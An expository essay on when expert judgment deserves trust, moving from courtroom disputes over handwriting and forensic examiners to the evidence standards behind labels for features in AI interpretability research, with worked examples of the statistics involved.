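Denbeaux and Risinger hold that when practitioners never find out whether they were right, only a properly designed test can justify trusting them. They argue by elimination that the expert's own word is not enough, the word of colleagues fails the astrology test, and practical success can't be observed. One could add a well-established theory that predicts the method will work, but that theory would itself have to be tested, and someone would still have to show that this practitioner can apply it.

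Berger finds a similar idea in *Daubert*. She writes that the Court's emphasis on testing suggested that experts should not rely on experience alone for a conclusion that would be easy to test. Denbeaux and Risinger think the exclusion of Carlson's testimony followed almost automatically, since he had neither tests nor feedback to support his judgment.

A test also has to resemble the work it is meant to assess. Document examiners, who compare handwriting to identify its author, regard some of their tasks as harder than others. Denbeaux and Risinger say it would "border on the ludicrous" to treat success at any one of these tasks as proof of skill at all of them. They would prefer a separate accuracy score for every practitioner on every task, which they compare to the "personal equations" nineteenth-century astronomers used to measure how each observer's readings tended to differ. Two researchers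 in Australia, Bryan Found and Doug Rogers, had begun a similar program for document examiners at the time, but Denbeaux and Risinger knew of none in the United States with published results.

Testing a whole group is their second choice, because an average can hide a weak member. If nine examiners score 95% and a tenth scores 45%, the group averages 90%, and the tenth can cite that figure in court. The average is even less informative if only the people believed to be the best take the test. A good score in a neutral setting also doesn't show that examiners are as accurate when they know which answer their client wants.

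### Why feedback is not enough

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached similar conclusions from a different direction in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment is often flawed, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition he admired. They expected to disagree but agreed most of the time.

They describe skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. This can work only if the environment is regular enough for the cues to be informative, and if the person has had enough opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

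Klein's evidence includes a study of nurses in intensive care units for newborns. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues the nurses were using. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings. Klein and his colleagues also studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan. The commanders used their experience of earlier fires to recognize a plausible plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem.

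The evidence that experienced judgment fails is more systematic. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

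Inconsistency explains part of this. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated from each clinician's answers how much weight they gave each of the test's 11 scales, then turned those weights into a formula. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Unlike the clinicians, a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores.

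The evidence that expert judgment fails is stronger than the evidence that it succeeds, because the studies of failure compared judgments with recorded outcomes. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, but an astrologer can have that kind of reputation too. Kahneman and Klein recognize the problem and require some sign that the reputation reflects objective success, such as fires that cause less damage. Still, their account of the nurses gives no error rate, so we can't tell how often a nurse raised a false alarm.

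In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggests why researchers had come to such different conclusions about experts. Those who found experts flawed had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found them impressive had concentrated on more stable subjects, such as physics. Shanteau argued that competence depends on knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, good strategies and a task that suits expertise. He thought researchers had paid too little attention to the task.

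According to Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors, accountants and chess masters, among others. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and court judges did poorly. The result for court judges is a concern because the legal system relies on them to screen other experts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some tasks and bad at others. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

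### Where the psychologists and the lawyers differ

Both of the lawyers' conditions concern what happens after a judgment. Kahneman and Klein add that the world must contain useful cues to learn. Stock picking appears to meet the lawyers' conditions, since someone who picks stocks soon learns whether the price rose and loses money when it falls. But Kahneman and Klein think skill at it is very unlikely to develop, because if public information reliably predicted a stock's performance, the price would already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler likewise write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable. Denbeaux and Risinger did not name this condition, but they left room for further ones.

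Long-term political forecasts face a similar obstacle. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that the task is to blame, because history is too complex to forecast that far ahead.

Denbeaux and Risinger disagree more directly with Kahneman and Klein about the penalty for mistakes. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without a penalty, and Kahneman and Klein don't include one among their conditions for skill. They do observe that people who face clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their expertise. A penalty may be more useful for making experts cautious, or for driving bad ones out of business, than for teaching them. Denbeaux and Risinger seem to think something similar, since they later restate their second condition as unambiguous feedback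 about success or failure.

The psychologists are also more tolerant of luck than the lawyers. A good poker player loses many hands that were worth playing, so a single result is weak evidence of the quality of a decision, but the player's skill becomes clear over many hands. The lawyers' demand for unmistakable results in most cases would be too strict if it applied to each decision, but a long record could satisfy its purpose.

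Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them did develop typhoid, which seemed to prove him right, but he was giving it to them.

Even accurate feedback may not change a confident person's mind. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate. The two psychologists conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, partly because correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same.

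### Forecasters, chicken sexers and handwriting examiners

Weather forecasters have close to ideal conditions for learning from experience. A forecaster who predicts a high of 60 degrees tomorrow learns the answer tomorrow, from a thermometer that the forecast cannot influence. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart analyzed such forecasts in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997). The forecasters were highly accurate on temperature and precipitation and agreed closely with one another. They beat an operational forecasting model and did about as well as a simple statistical formula. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, and a task's predictability was an excellent guide to the accuracy of its forecasts. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters do less well at predicting hail.

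Chicken sexers also learn whether they were right, though more slowly. When a chick they called female grows a rooster's comb, the farmer who paid for hens has reason to complain. Denbeaux and Risinger give no accuracy figures for chicken sexers. They argue that the work could teach a reliable skill, and a hatchery could easily measure its sorters' accuracy.

Handwriting examiners usually work on documents whose authorship is in dispute. If an examiner attributes a signature to the wrong person, nothing about the document changes, and the true author may have good reason to stay silent. Denbeaux and Risinger conclude that examiners normally get no unambiguous feedback, so they are in the same position as Carlson. The main difference is that examiners belong to a community that shares methods and beliefs, but astrologers do too, so belonging to such a community doesn't show that their judgments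 are reliable.

The committee took a more favorable view. Its note cites a handwriting examiner as an example of acceptable testimony from experience, because he had years of practice and extensive training and had explained his methodology in detail, but an astrologer could offer all of that too. The citation is also weaker support than it looks, because the appeals court in that 1997 case decided only that admitting his testimony was within the trial judge's discretion. Denbeaux and Risinger have the better argument about what his experience could prove. Whether handwriting examiners are accurate is a separate question that a test could answer.

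| Judgment | Does the practitioner learn the right answer? | Do mistakes cost the practitioner? | Can the available cues predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's temperature | Yes, the next day | Yes, in reputation | Yes |
| Sex of a chick | Yes, as the birds grow | Yes, if customers complain | Yes |
| Future price of a stock | Yes | Yes, for those who invest their own money | Hardly at all |
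| Author of a disputed signature | Rarely | Rarely | Needs testing |
| Cause of failure in a worn-out tire | Not in Carlson's practice | Not in Carlson's practice | Needs testing |

### Questions with no single right answer

The strongest objection to Denbeaux and Risinger is that their conditions could exclude experts courts sensibly rely on. Two competent appraisers may value the same field at $400,000 and $450,000, and there may be no fact that makes either of them wrong. If the question has no single right answer, no result can be unmistakably right or wrong, and a rule that strictly required such results would exclude both appraisers, however much they know about land.

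Denbeaux and Risinger reply that their conditions apply to experts who claim to determine specific facts. They say weaker grounds may be enough in areas with "no one right answer", such as land valuation. They also leave room for special arguments that courts should be more or less demanding with economic and moral valuations. This exception does not help Carlson, because the tire either had a defect that caused the blowout or it did not.

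The reply is persuasive but brief, and it doesn't say how to separate matters of judgment from factual questions. An expert who never gets feedback has an incentive to describe a factual question as a matter of judgment. A useful test is whether two experts who disagree could both be right. Two appraisers perhaps could, but two examiners who attribute a signature to different people could not, even if nobody ever finds out who signed it.

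For questions with no right answer, Shanteau and the psychologist David Weiss later proposed a more modest check. A good judge should at least give similar answers to similar cases and different answers to different ones. An appraiser who values the same field at $400,000 on Monday and $700,000 on Friday fails this check. But passing it proves little, because an astrologer who gives every Leo one reading and every Virgo another would do very well.

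### A checklist for any practice

1. What exactly does the practitioner claim to know, and could two people who disagree about it both be right?
2. After an ordinary case, does the practitioner learn the right answer from a source that their own judgment did not influence?
3. How soon does the answer arrive, and in what share of cases?
4. What does a mistake cost the person who made it?
5. Is there evidence that the available cues can predict the answer at all?
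6. Does the case in question resemble the ones that provided the feedback?
7. Could an astrologer offer the same reasons for trust?
8. If the feedback is missing or misleading, how did this practitioner score on a realistic test with known answers?

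## The dispute over calling a field a skill or a science

American courts had long accepted handwriting examiners before anyone pressed the examiners hard to prove their accuracy. In 1995 a federal judge in New York concluded that handwriting comparison was a practical skill, not a science, and let an examiner testify on that basis. Interpretability researchers now have a similar disagreement about what to call their field, and they also disagree about how much evidence they should give the people who rely on them.

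### The harbor pilot and the forged signature

Prosecutors accused Roberta and Eileen Starzecpyzel of stealing more than 100 works of art from Roberta's aunt, Ethel Brownstone, and sending them to Sotheby's and Christie's for sale. Two documents from 1985 and 1986 were signed in Brownstone's name. Gus Lesnevich, a document examiner, compared those signatures with 224 genuine ones and concluded that they were forgeries. He listed eight differences, including the slant of the capital E, which leaned to the right in 219 of the genuine signatures. Only the other five had a slant like the one in the disputed signatures.

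The defendants asked the court to exclude this evidence. McKenna (1995) refused in *United States v. Starzecpyzel*, although the three-day hearing had gone badly for the examiners. Nobody signs their name the same way twice, so an examiner has to tell one person's normal variation from the difference between two people. McKenna asked Mary Wenderoth Kelly, vice-president of the board that certifies examiners, to suppose that a writer's letters usually slanted between 8 and 12 degrees, and asked whether a slant of 14, 17 or 19 degrees would point to someone else. She said examiners had no such numerical standard. When a lawyer asked for a study to support her confidence in the field's principles, she could not name one from memory.

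McKenna found the data on error rates sparse and disputed. A defense expert said that examiners in one study had reached the right answer 52% of the time and lay people 50%. Scientists in related fields were either unfamiliar with document examination or critical of it, and its recent textbooks still relied on a work published in 1910 and again in 1929. McKenna wrote that he would have to exclude the testimony if *Daubert* applied.

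McKenna decided that *Daubert* did not apply, because it covered only scientific testimony. He compared examiners to harbor pilots, who learn a waterway by navigating it repeatedly. He argued that a wise passenger facing a difficult maneuver would prefer a pilot who had spent less time on abstract mathematics and more time controlling the vessel. He thought the law did not generally expect people with such skills to explain the theory behind them, publish their techniques or test them extensively.

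This solution had advantages. Many useful witnesses, such as real estate appraisers, would do badly if a judge asked about their peer-reviewed publications. The solution also let McKenna be frank about the field's weaknesses without excluding evidence that courts had used for years. He drafted an instruction telling jurors that examiners were "more like artisans" than scientists. He considered barring the profession's nine-level scale of confidence because no one had shown that examiners could make such fine distinctions. He limited his ruling to whether a signature was genuine and did not address the harder task of identifying the forger.

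But document examiners differ from pilots in the most important respect, because they usually don't find out when they have misjudged a signature, whereas a pilot who misjudges the channel runs aground. McKenna showed that people can acquire skill without science, but he had little evidence that document examiners had done so. He compensated for the lack of evidence partly by faulting the defendants for not proving that examiners were unreliable.

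He also reasoned that, as a matter of "simple logic", more points of comparison mean greater certainty. Whether they do depends on how the examiner finds them. Suppose an examiner can compare 200 details of a signature, and each takes an unusual form in 2% of the person's genuine signatures. A genuine signature will then have four unusual details on average. If the details vary independently, about one genuine signature in twenty will have eight or more. Eight differences may still be good evidence of forgery, but nobody can tell how strong it is without knowing how many details the examiner checked and how often genuine signatures differ as much.

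### After the exemption ended

*Kumho Tire* ended McKenna's approach in 1999 by requiring judges to check the reliability of skilled witnesses too. A judge could still call examiners artisans, but the examiners now had to show that they were reliable.

Judges did not agree on what examiners had to show. Denbeaux and Risinger found 21 federal rulings on challenges to handwriting testimony in the first four years or so after *Kumho Tire*. Eight were appeals, and in all eight the higher court upheld the decision to let the examiner testify, although in one the trial judge had not allowed the examiner to say who wrote the document. The 13 trial courts split three ways:

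| Trial court's decision | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded the testimony | 4 | *Saelee* |
| Admitted it with significant limits | 5 | *Hidalgo* |
| Admitted it in full | 4 | *Prime* |

In *United States v. Saelee* (2001), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, the government offered only the testimony of its own examiner, who listed his training, professional memberships and previous court appearances. Practitioners of an unreliable method could list similar credentials. In *United States v. Hidalgo* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona identified a problem with research claiming that no two people write alike. Examiners also maintain that no one writes the same way twice, so it is hard to see how the research could establish that no two participants wrote identically. Yet Lasnik (2002), in *United States v. Prime*, admitted an examiner's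 testimony without such limits.

Most of the judges had asked whether handwriting comparison as a whole was reliable, and Denbeaux and Risinger objected to that question more than to the outcomes. Only two of the trial judges came close to identifying the particular task in the case and looking for evidence about it, and both excluded the testimony. The professors also criticized one of the other exclusions because the judge had followed earlier rulings without checking whether their reasons applied. McKenna had defined the task better than many of his successors, since he at least separated detecting a forgery from naming the forger.

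The disagreement continued in 2016, when Judge Jed Rakoff, who sat in the same court as McKenna had, excluded a handwriting expert. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences lists a presentation on the ruling (AAFS, 2017).

### Experience against measured accuracy

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, reviewed several forensic methods that compare two samples to see whether they share a source, including fingerprint comparison and the matching of bullets to guns. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, concluded that neither experience nor good professional practice can substitute for measured accuracy in these methods, which is almost the opposite of McKenna's view.

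PCAST accepted that a surgeon might draw on experience to judge whether another surgeon had acted appropriately. But it argued that how often two different guns leave similar marks is an empirical question, which nobody can settle by consulting their own judgment. Casework doesn't settle it either, because examiners rarely learn which of their matches were wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the agency knew of only one mistake in that many identifications and he assumed there were no others. According to PCAST, later studies by the FBI's laboratory pointed to a rate of roughly one in several hundred.

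PCAST also found that a written theory may add nothing to an examiner's judgment. Under the theory published by firearms examiners, an examiner may say that two marks came from the same tool if they are in "sufficient agreement", defined as agreement so close that it is a "practical impossibility" for different tools to have made them. PCAST objected that this was circular, and the FBI Laboratory answered by defining practical impossibility in terms of sufficient agreement.

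For methods that depend on human judgment, PCAST would accept only black-box studies as proof. In such a study, many examiners judge many pairs of samples, and researchers who know the right answers count how often the examiners are correct. The examiners don't have to explain how they reach their judgments, so people can pass on skill alone, as a harbor pilot could without knowing any fluid dynamics.

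The Justice Department replied in a statement on January 13, 2021, after several courts had cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners could say. Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021), sent on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the statement was unsigned and asks the department to retract it.

The department's best argument, made in the abstract of the *United States Department of Justice Statement on the PCAST Report*, is that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. A study's result depends on who took part and which samples they saw. The study may also leave out safeguards that laboratories use in practice, such as verification by a second examiner. Kaminar, defending forensic evidence for an audience of prosecutors, adds that these studies measure the error rates of the participants,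 not of the method or discipline.

Both points are sound, but they don't favor the examiner as much as the department suggests. If a study's error rate doesn't apply to the case in court, the examiner knows less about the chance of a mistake and should sound less confident. And if error rates are specific to individuals, the obvious response is to test the examiner who will testify. PCAST also wanted this, because studies had found that accuracy varied considerably between examiners.

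The department was less convincing when it argued that examiners do not measure anything, since they compare samples by eye and state their conclusions in words. The Innocence Project (2021) replied that this missed PCAST's point, and a commentary from Temple Law called the argument illogical. A conclusion stated in words can still be wrong. PCAST used the example of a pregnancy test, which can also give its result in a word, to explain why someone has to count false results.

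By the end, the two sides were closer than their language implied. The U.S. Department of Justice defended firearms examiners partly by citing studies in which false positive rates were mostly around 1% or less, and called this a good measure of the potential rate of error. It therefore agreed with PCAST that measurements matter, but wanted to weigh all the relevant research instead of only the studies that met all of PCAST's criteria. That is reasonable if the other studies are informative, though several studies with the same flaw may be no better than one.

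The department also said that the best protection against a false accusation is the chance to retest the evidence. Retesting helps less when the second examiner has the same training and blind spots as the first.

### What the name changes

Calling a field a skill or a science can change who has to produce evidence of its members' accuracy, but not how often they are right. McKenna thought that a field claiming to be a science had to be tested if testing was possible. After classifying examiners as skilled, he said the law had never demanded such proof of them.

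Whether a field is called a skill or a science can also change whose opinion counts. When McKenna treated handwriting comparison as a possible science, he looked for support among researchers who study motor control and pattern recognition and found none. Document examiners undoubtedly accepted it, but he noted that their community included no financially disinterested parties, such as academics.

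A field's name also affects how its audience judges it. McKenna worried that jurors who heard about "laboratories" and levels of probability would trust examiners more than the evidence justified, and he spoke of artisans to prevent that. An honest label can therefore do some good, but it becomes harmful when people treat it as a reason not to measure accuracy, or when practitioners claim scientific authority in public but say their craft is exempt from scientific standards when someone asks for their error rate.

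### Careful looking in interpretability

"Zoom In" (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, is the classic defense of careful qualitative observation in interpretability. McKenna had used the word "skill" to free examiners from scientific tests. Olah and his colleagues did nearly the reverse, arguing that patient observation could be a science. They compared their work to early microscopy, when people learned a great deal about living things by looking closely and describing what they saw.

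"Zoom In" acknowledged that the field had no agreed methods and no shared way to evaluate results. Some researchers wanted a numerical score for interpretability methods, and others wanted to study whether explanations helped users. "Zoom In" proposed a third approach, modeled on the natural sciences, in which researchers would make falsifiable claims about small parts of a network. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections.

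Their main example was a family of neurons in an image-recognition network that they called curve detectors. They offered seven kinds of evidence. Some came from observation, such as examining the photographs that most strongly activated a neuron. Others were closer to experiments. They drew curves at different angles and recorded the neurons' responses, and they set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand to test whether they understood the mechanism well enough to rebuild it.

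This is much better evidence than an expert's assurance, because several of those checks could have failed. It shows that qualitative work can be tested. But a strong case for one family of neurons is weak evidence of how often the same researchers would be right about a neuron they had examined for ten minutes, and it doesn't show that other people who adopt their approach will be as careful.

### A dead salmon and a random network

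*Zoom In* left open how much checking a typical finding needs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat claims about a network's internals as statistical inferences. The title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The researchers had run very many comparisons without correcting for the false positives expected by chance.

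The equivalent of a dead salmon in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In the paper's demonstration, the researchers randomized the weights of BERT, an early language model, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment of the reviews to some extent.

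A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because even a random network passes along some information about which words are in a sentence, so a classifier may find real information about sentiment there. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to work out sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar findings by other researchers that sparse autoencoders can produce apparently interpretable features from random networks. An analyst who finds equally convincing features in a trained network and a random one has not shown that training created them.

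The paper's remedy begins with a comparison of this kind, but its authors think the deeper trouble is that the available evidence often fits several incompatible explanations. They define the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = E[D(a(q), Sₑ(q))]

Here q is a question about the network, a(q) is the true answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference between the two answers. E is the average over the questions the researcher chose to ask. The task is "identifiable" if exactly one candidate explanation has the lowest error. When several tie, the researcher cannot use the data to choose between them.

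The plural-noun feature is an example. Suppose the candidate labels are "plural nouns" and "words ending in s", and the questions are whether the feature is active on "keys", "dogs" and "windows". Both labels predict all three answers, so both have an error of zero. If we add "children" and "bus", and the feature is active on the first but not the second, "plural nouns" still has an error of zero, but "words ending in s" is wrong on two words out of five, an error of 0.4. No amount of experience would help someone choose between the labels from the first three words, but anyone could choose after seeing the results for the other two.

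### Standards of explanation and practical usefulness

Some researchers would choose between tied explanations by applying explicit standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop criteria for good explanations in interpretability, including simplicity. Written standards are better than taste because other people can check whether an analyst followed them. Still, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments on small networks in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers had selected for both accuracy and small size. Simplicity can rule out needlessly complicated explanations, but it can't decide between equally simple ones.

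Others prefer to judge an explanation by whether it is useful. If an alarm built on a "deception" feature catches a model's lies, perhaps it doesn't matter whether the analyst found the feature by science or by instinct. This approach is appealing because the alarm's failures can provide the feedback that handwriting examiners lack. The paper takes a similarly pragmatic view but insists that usefulness also needs a comparison. An alarm that catches 80% of lies in a test is much less impressive if one built the same way from a random network catches 78%.

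Even a fair test of usefulness is mainly evidence for the use tested. The alarm might work because the feature tracks evasive wording, which happened to accompany the lies in the test. A company could reasonably keep using the alarm for similar conversations, but it would not be justified in telling a regulator that it had found where the model represents deception.

Realists think that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a good case that realists have more reason than anyone to worry about ties between competing explanations, because they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. This is a reply to realists who might regard statistical caution as beside the point.

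### Skill in finding an idea and skill as proof of it

The statistical proposal makes an exception for exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A researcher who browses features for an afternoon and suspects that one of them tracks deception does not need to report an error rate for that suspicion. Intuition and taste are valuable here because there are far more possible hypotheses than anyone can test. The researcher needs further evidence only when asking others to believe the suspicion.

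Hospitals already work this way. The experienced nurses who sensed infections in newborns gave doctors a good reason to order a blood test, which could then show whether the nurses were right. The nurses did not have to explain their hunches first, and demanding an explanation might have produced a misleading one. McKenna cites a study of document examiners which concluded that many of their decisions are probably hard to put into words, and that some of their explanations are "post factum recreations of the reasoning process."

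Skilled judgment can also count as evidence once someone has measured its accuracy. If a nurse's hunches had been right 95 times out of 100 in similar cases, the next hunch would be substantial evidence even before a blood test came back. Black-box studies aim to provide such a record for forensic examiners. An interpretability analyst's labels could also count as evidence if the analyst had a good record on similar features, even if the analyst could not explain how the labels came to mind.

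On this view, much of the dispute disappears. "Zoom In" defends looking as a way to discover things and also asks for claims that could be proved wrong. "Dead Salmons" doesn't object to exploration but asks for stronger evidence afterward. The two differ mainly over how much a striking observation proves before anyone has run a formal comparison. It seems to prove quite a lot for the curve detectors, which researchers also replaced with hand-built ones, but it proves very little for a label based on ten passages.

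Testing explanations still requires judgment, because someone has to choose which explanations to compare and which questions to ask. If an analyst never thinks of "words ending in s", then "plural nouns" may beat weaker explanations even in a rigorous test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework cannot stop researchers from setting up a test that favors the explanation they like. The framework does require them to report their choices, so that readers can recognize a short list of candidates as an assumption.

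Discovery and proof are also hard to keep separate in front of an audience. McKenna divided an examiner's work into two stages: noticing similarities and differences between signatures, and inferring whether the disputed one was genuine. Jurors could check the first stage for themselves but not the second, so he considered admitting only testimony about the first. He decided against it partly because jurors would probably guess the examiner's conclusion anyway.

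PCAST identified another problem with letting jurors judge a match for themselves. It quoted an earlier judge's remark that, without probabilities, jurors can't tell whether the pattern is as common as pictures with two eyes or as unique as the *Mona Lisa*. The same problem can arise when an interpretability researcher presents ten highlighted passages about lying without naming the feature. Most readers will label it "deception" themselves, without knowing how many other features would have produced ten equally good passages.

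## How people label features, and how far they agree

A label such as "deception" usually reaches other people without any record of how someone chose which passages to read, decided which of their shared properties mattered, and picked the wording. Careful people can make those decisions differently, and several studies from 2026 measured how often they do.

### From passages to a label

There is no official procedure, but labeling by hand usually involves five steps. Each one leaves the analyst something to choose.

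1. **Collect texts on which the feature is active.** The analyst chooses where the texts come from, how many to read, and whether to include weak activity as well as strong.
2. **Look for a pattern.** The analyst chooses what kind of pattern to look for (spelling, grammar, topic or tone) and how many exceptions to tolerate.
3. **Try near misses,** which are texts that almost fit the pattern. The analyst chooses them, and so decides how hard the test will be.
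4. **Compare similar features.** The analyst chooses how similar another feature must be to deserve a look.
5. **Write the label.** The analyst chooses how broad the words should be, and whether they describe what activates the feature or what the feature does to the model's output.

An analyst can mislabel a feature if the example texts leave out what activates it. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that interprets features. One feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, came with 45 stored examples, which mostly highlighted the English word "the". The agent then tried nearly every token in the model's vocabulary, about 256,000 words and fragments of words, and found that the feature was active on "InThe" and on Italian words such as "nella", which means "in the". None of these tokens appeared in the 45 examples, so an analyst who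 relied on the examples might well have labeled the feature "the". Another feature was inactive on every token alone but active on 39 tokens when they followed "Despite", including "flawless" and "manageable".

People also tend to look for some patterns more than others. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". An analyst looking for a shared meaning might try friendship or letter writing before noticing the misspellings. One expert in the study said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

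Liu and colleagues turn the test with near misses into a score:

S = 2AB / (A + B)

A is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and B is the share of near misses that do not. Suppose a feature labeled "plural nouns" is active on 9 of 10 plural nouns and inactive on 6 of 10 near misses such as "bus". Then A is 0.9, B is 0.6 and S is 0.72. Liu and colleagues require both A and B to reach 0.8, so this label fails. But if the analyst had chosen "purple" and "Tuesday" as near misses, B might have been 1 and the label would have passed.

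Analysts can spot some mistakes only by comparing two features. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found one feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". Each looked sensible alone, but the first apparently covered every "sta" word except "state", an exception with no conceptual basis. Anyone who used it to find words beginning with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

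The last step is to choose the words. The agent built by Liu and colleagues first described one feature as a mixture of "added" and words about supplements. After five rounds of testing, it narrowed the description to words in several languages for adding or having been added, and explicitly excluded "extra" and "supplementary". The analyst also has to decide whether to describe what activates a feature or what the feature makes the model more likely to write. Liu and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on words about cats and makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". Both "cats" and "affection" would be defensible labels. Such differences between cause and effect may be common. A language model judged that the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features whose causes and effects the agent had described well.

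### Agreement beyond chance

With so many choices, it is natural to ask whether two analysts would reach the same result. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who both say "good" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each analyst kept using each label at the same rate but judged independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

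Suppose two analysts each judge whether the labels of 100 features are good or bad.

| | Analyst B says good | Analyst B says bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst A says good** | 70 | 10 |
| **Analyst A says bad** | 10 | 10 |

The two analysts agree on 80 of the 100 features, so pₒ is 0.80. Each says "good" 80% of the time, so by chance they would both say "good" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of features and both say "bad" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That makes pₑ 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which means their agreement is just over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

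Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If both analysts had instead said "good" on 40 features and "bad" on 40, and split the other 20 evenly, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be 0.60. Kappas from studies with different mixes are thus only roughly comparable. Like any measure of agreement, kappa can't show legal reliability.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a visual tool for checking labels that language models have written. Three interpretability researchers used it on all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the model above. The experts did not write labels themselves. They read passages on which the features were active, compared them with machine-written descriptions, and sorted the features into five categories:

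- **Well explained:** the descriptions match the pattern in the passages.
- **Missed syntax:** the descriptions overlook a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word.
- **Missed context:** they overlook a shared topic, field or tone.
- **Noisy:** the passages have no coherent pattern to describe.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept arbitrarily, like the "sta" pair.

Reading the passages for all 16,384 features would take more than an afternoon, so the experts gave final verdicts by hand on only 88, 85 and 106 of them, in about two hours. A small classifier trained on each expert's own judgments then sorted the rest.

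Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, which researchers conventionally call moderate to substantial agreement. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated "well explained" from "noisy". Each pair had given final verdicts by hand on only 16 to 25 of the same features. If the kappas were calculated from those features, a different set could easily have produced different figures.

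Kim and colleagues needed reference answers to measure accuracy as well as agreement. They produced them for the 233 features on which at least one expert had given a final verdict by hand. One of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, labeled these features independently, without seeing the experts' verdicts. The author then consulted the model's reasons and settled the final answers. This took about eight hours, longer than the experts spent on theirs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers reflect the author's interpretation of the categories rather than independent truth. An expert's score therefore shows how closely the expert agreed with one careful judge who had help from a language model.

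The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so a category with 11 features counts as much as one with 100. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of features the expert placed in a category that belong there, and recall R is the share of features belonging in the category that the expert placed there.

| Who or what gave the verdicts | Macro-F1 |
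|---|---|
| Automatic thresholds, with no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert, by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
| The classifier trained on one expert | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert and that expert's classifier together | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts and their classifiers | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |

Pooling three experts seems to raise the score from about 0.40 to 0.62, mostly because their verdicts replace the classifier's. At least one expert had judged each of the 233 features by hand, so the pooled verdicts didn't need the classifier. Replacing it produced a net gain of 158 correct answers across the three sessions, while majority voting on features that several experts had judged produced a net gain of nine. The pooled score is also no better than a single expert's score by hand. These results are a good reason to have people look at more features, but they are weak evidence that a panel judges a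 given feature better than one person does.

The pooled score also doesn't cover the other 16,000 or so features, where every verdict still came from a classifier. Small differences between the experts became large ones there: one expert put three features in "missed syntax" by hand, and the classifier raised the total to 70, while another put six there, and the total rose to 1,187. However, the 233 features were unusually hard, because the software had selected ambiguous ones for the experts.

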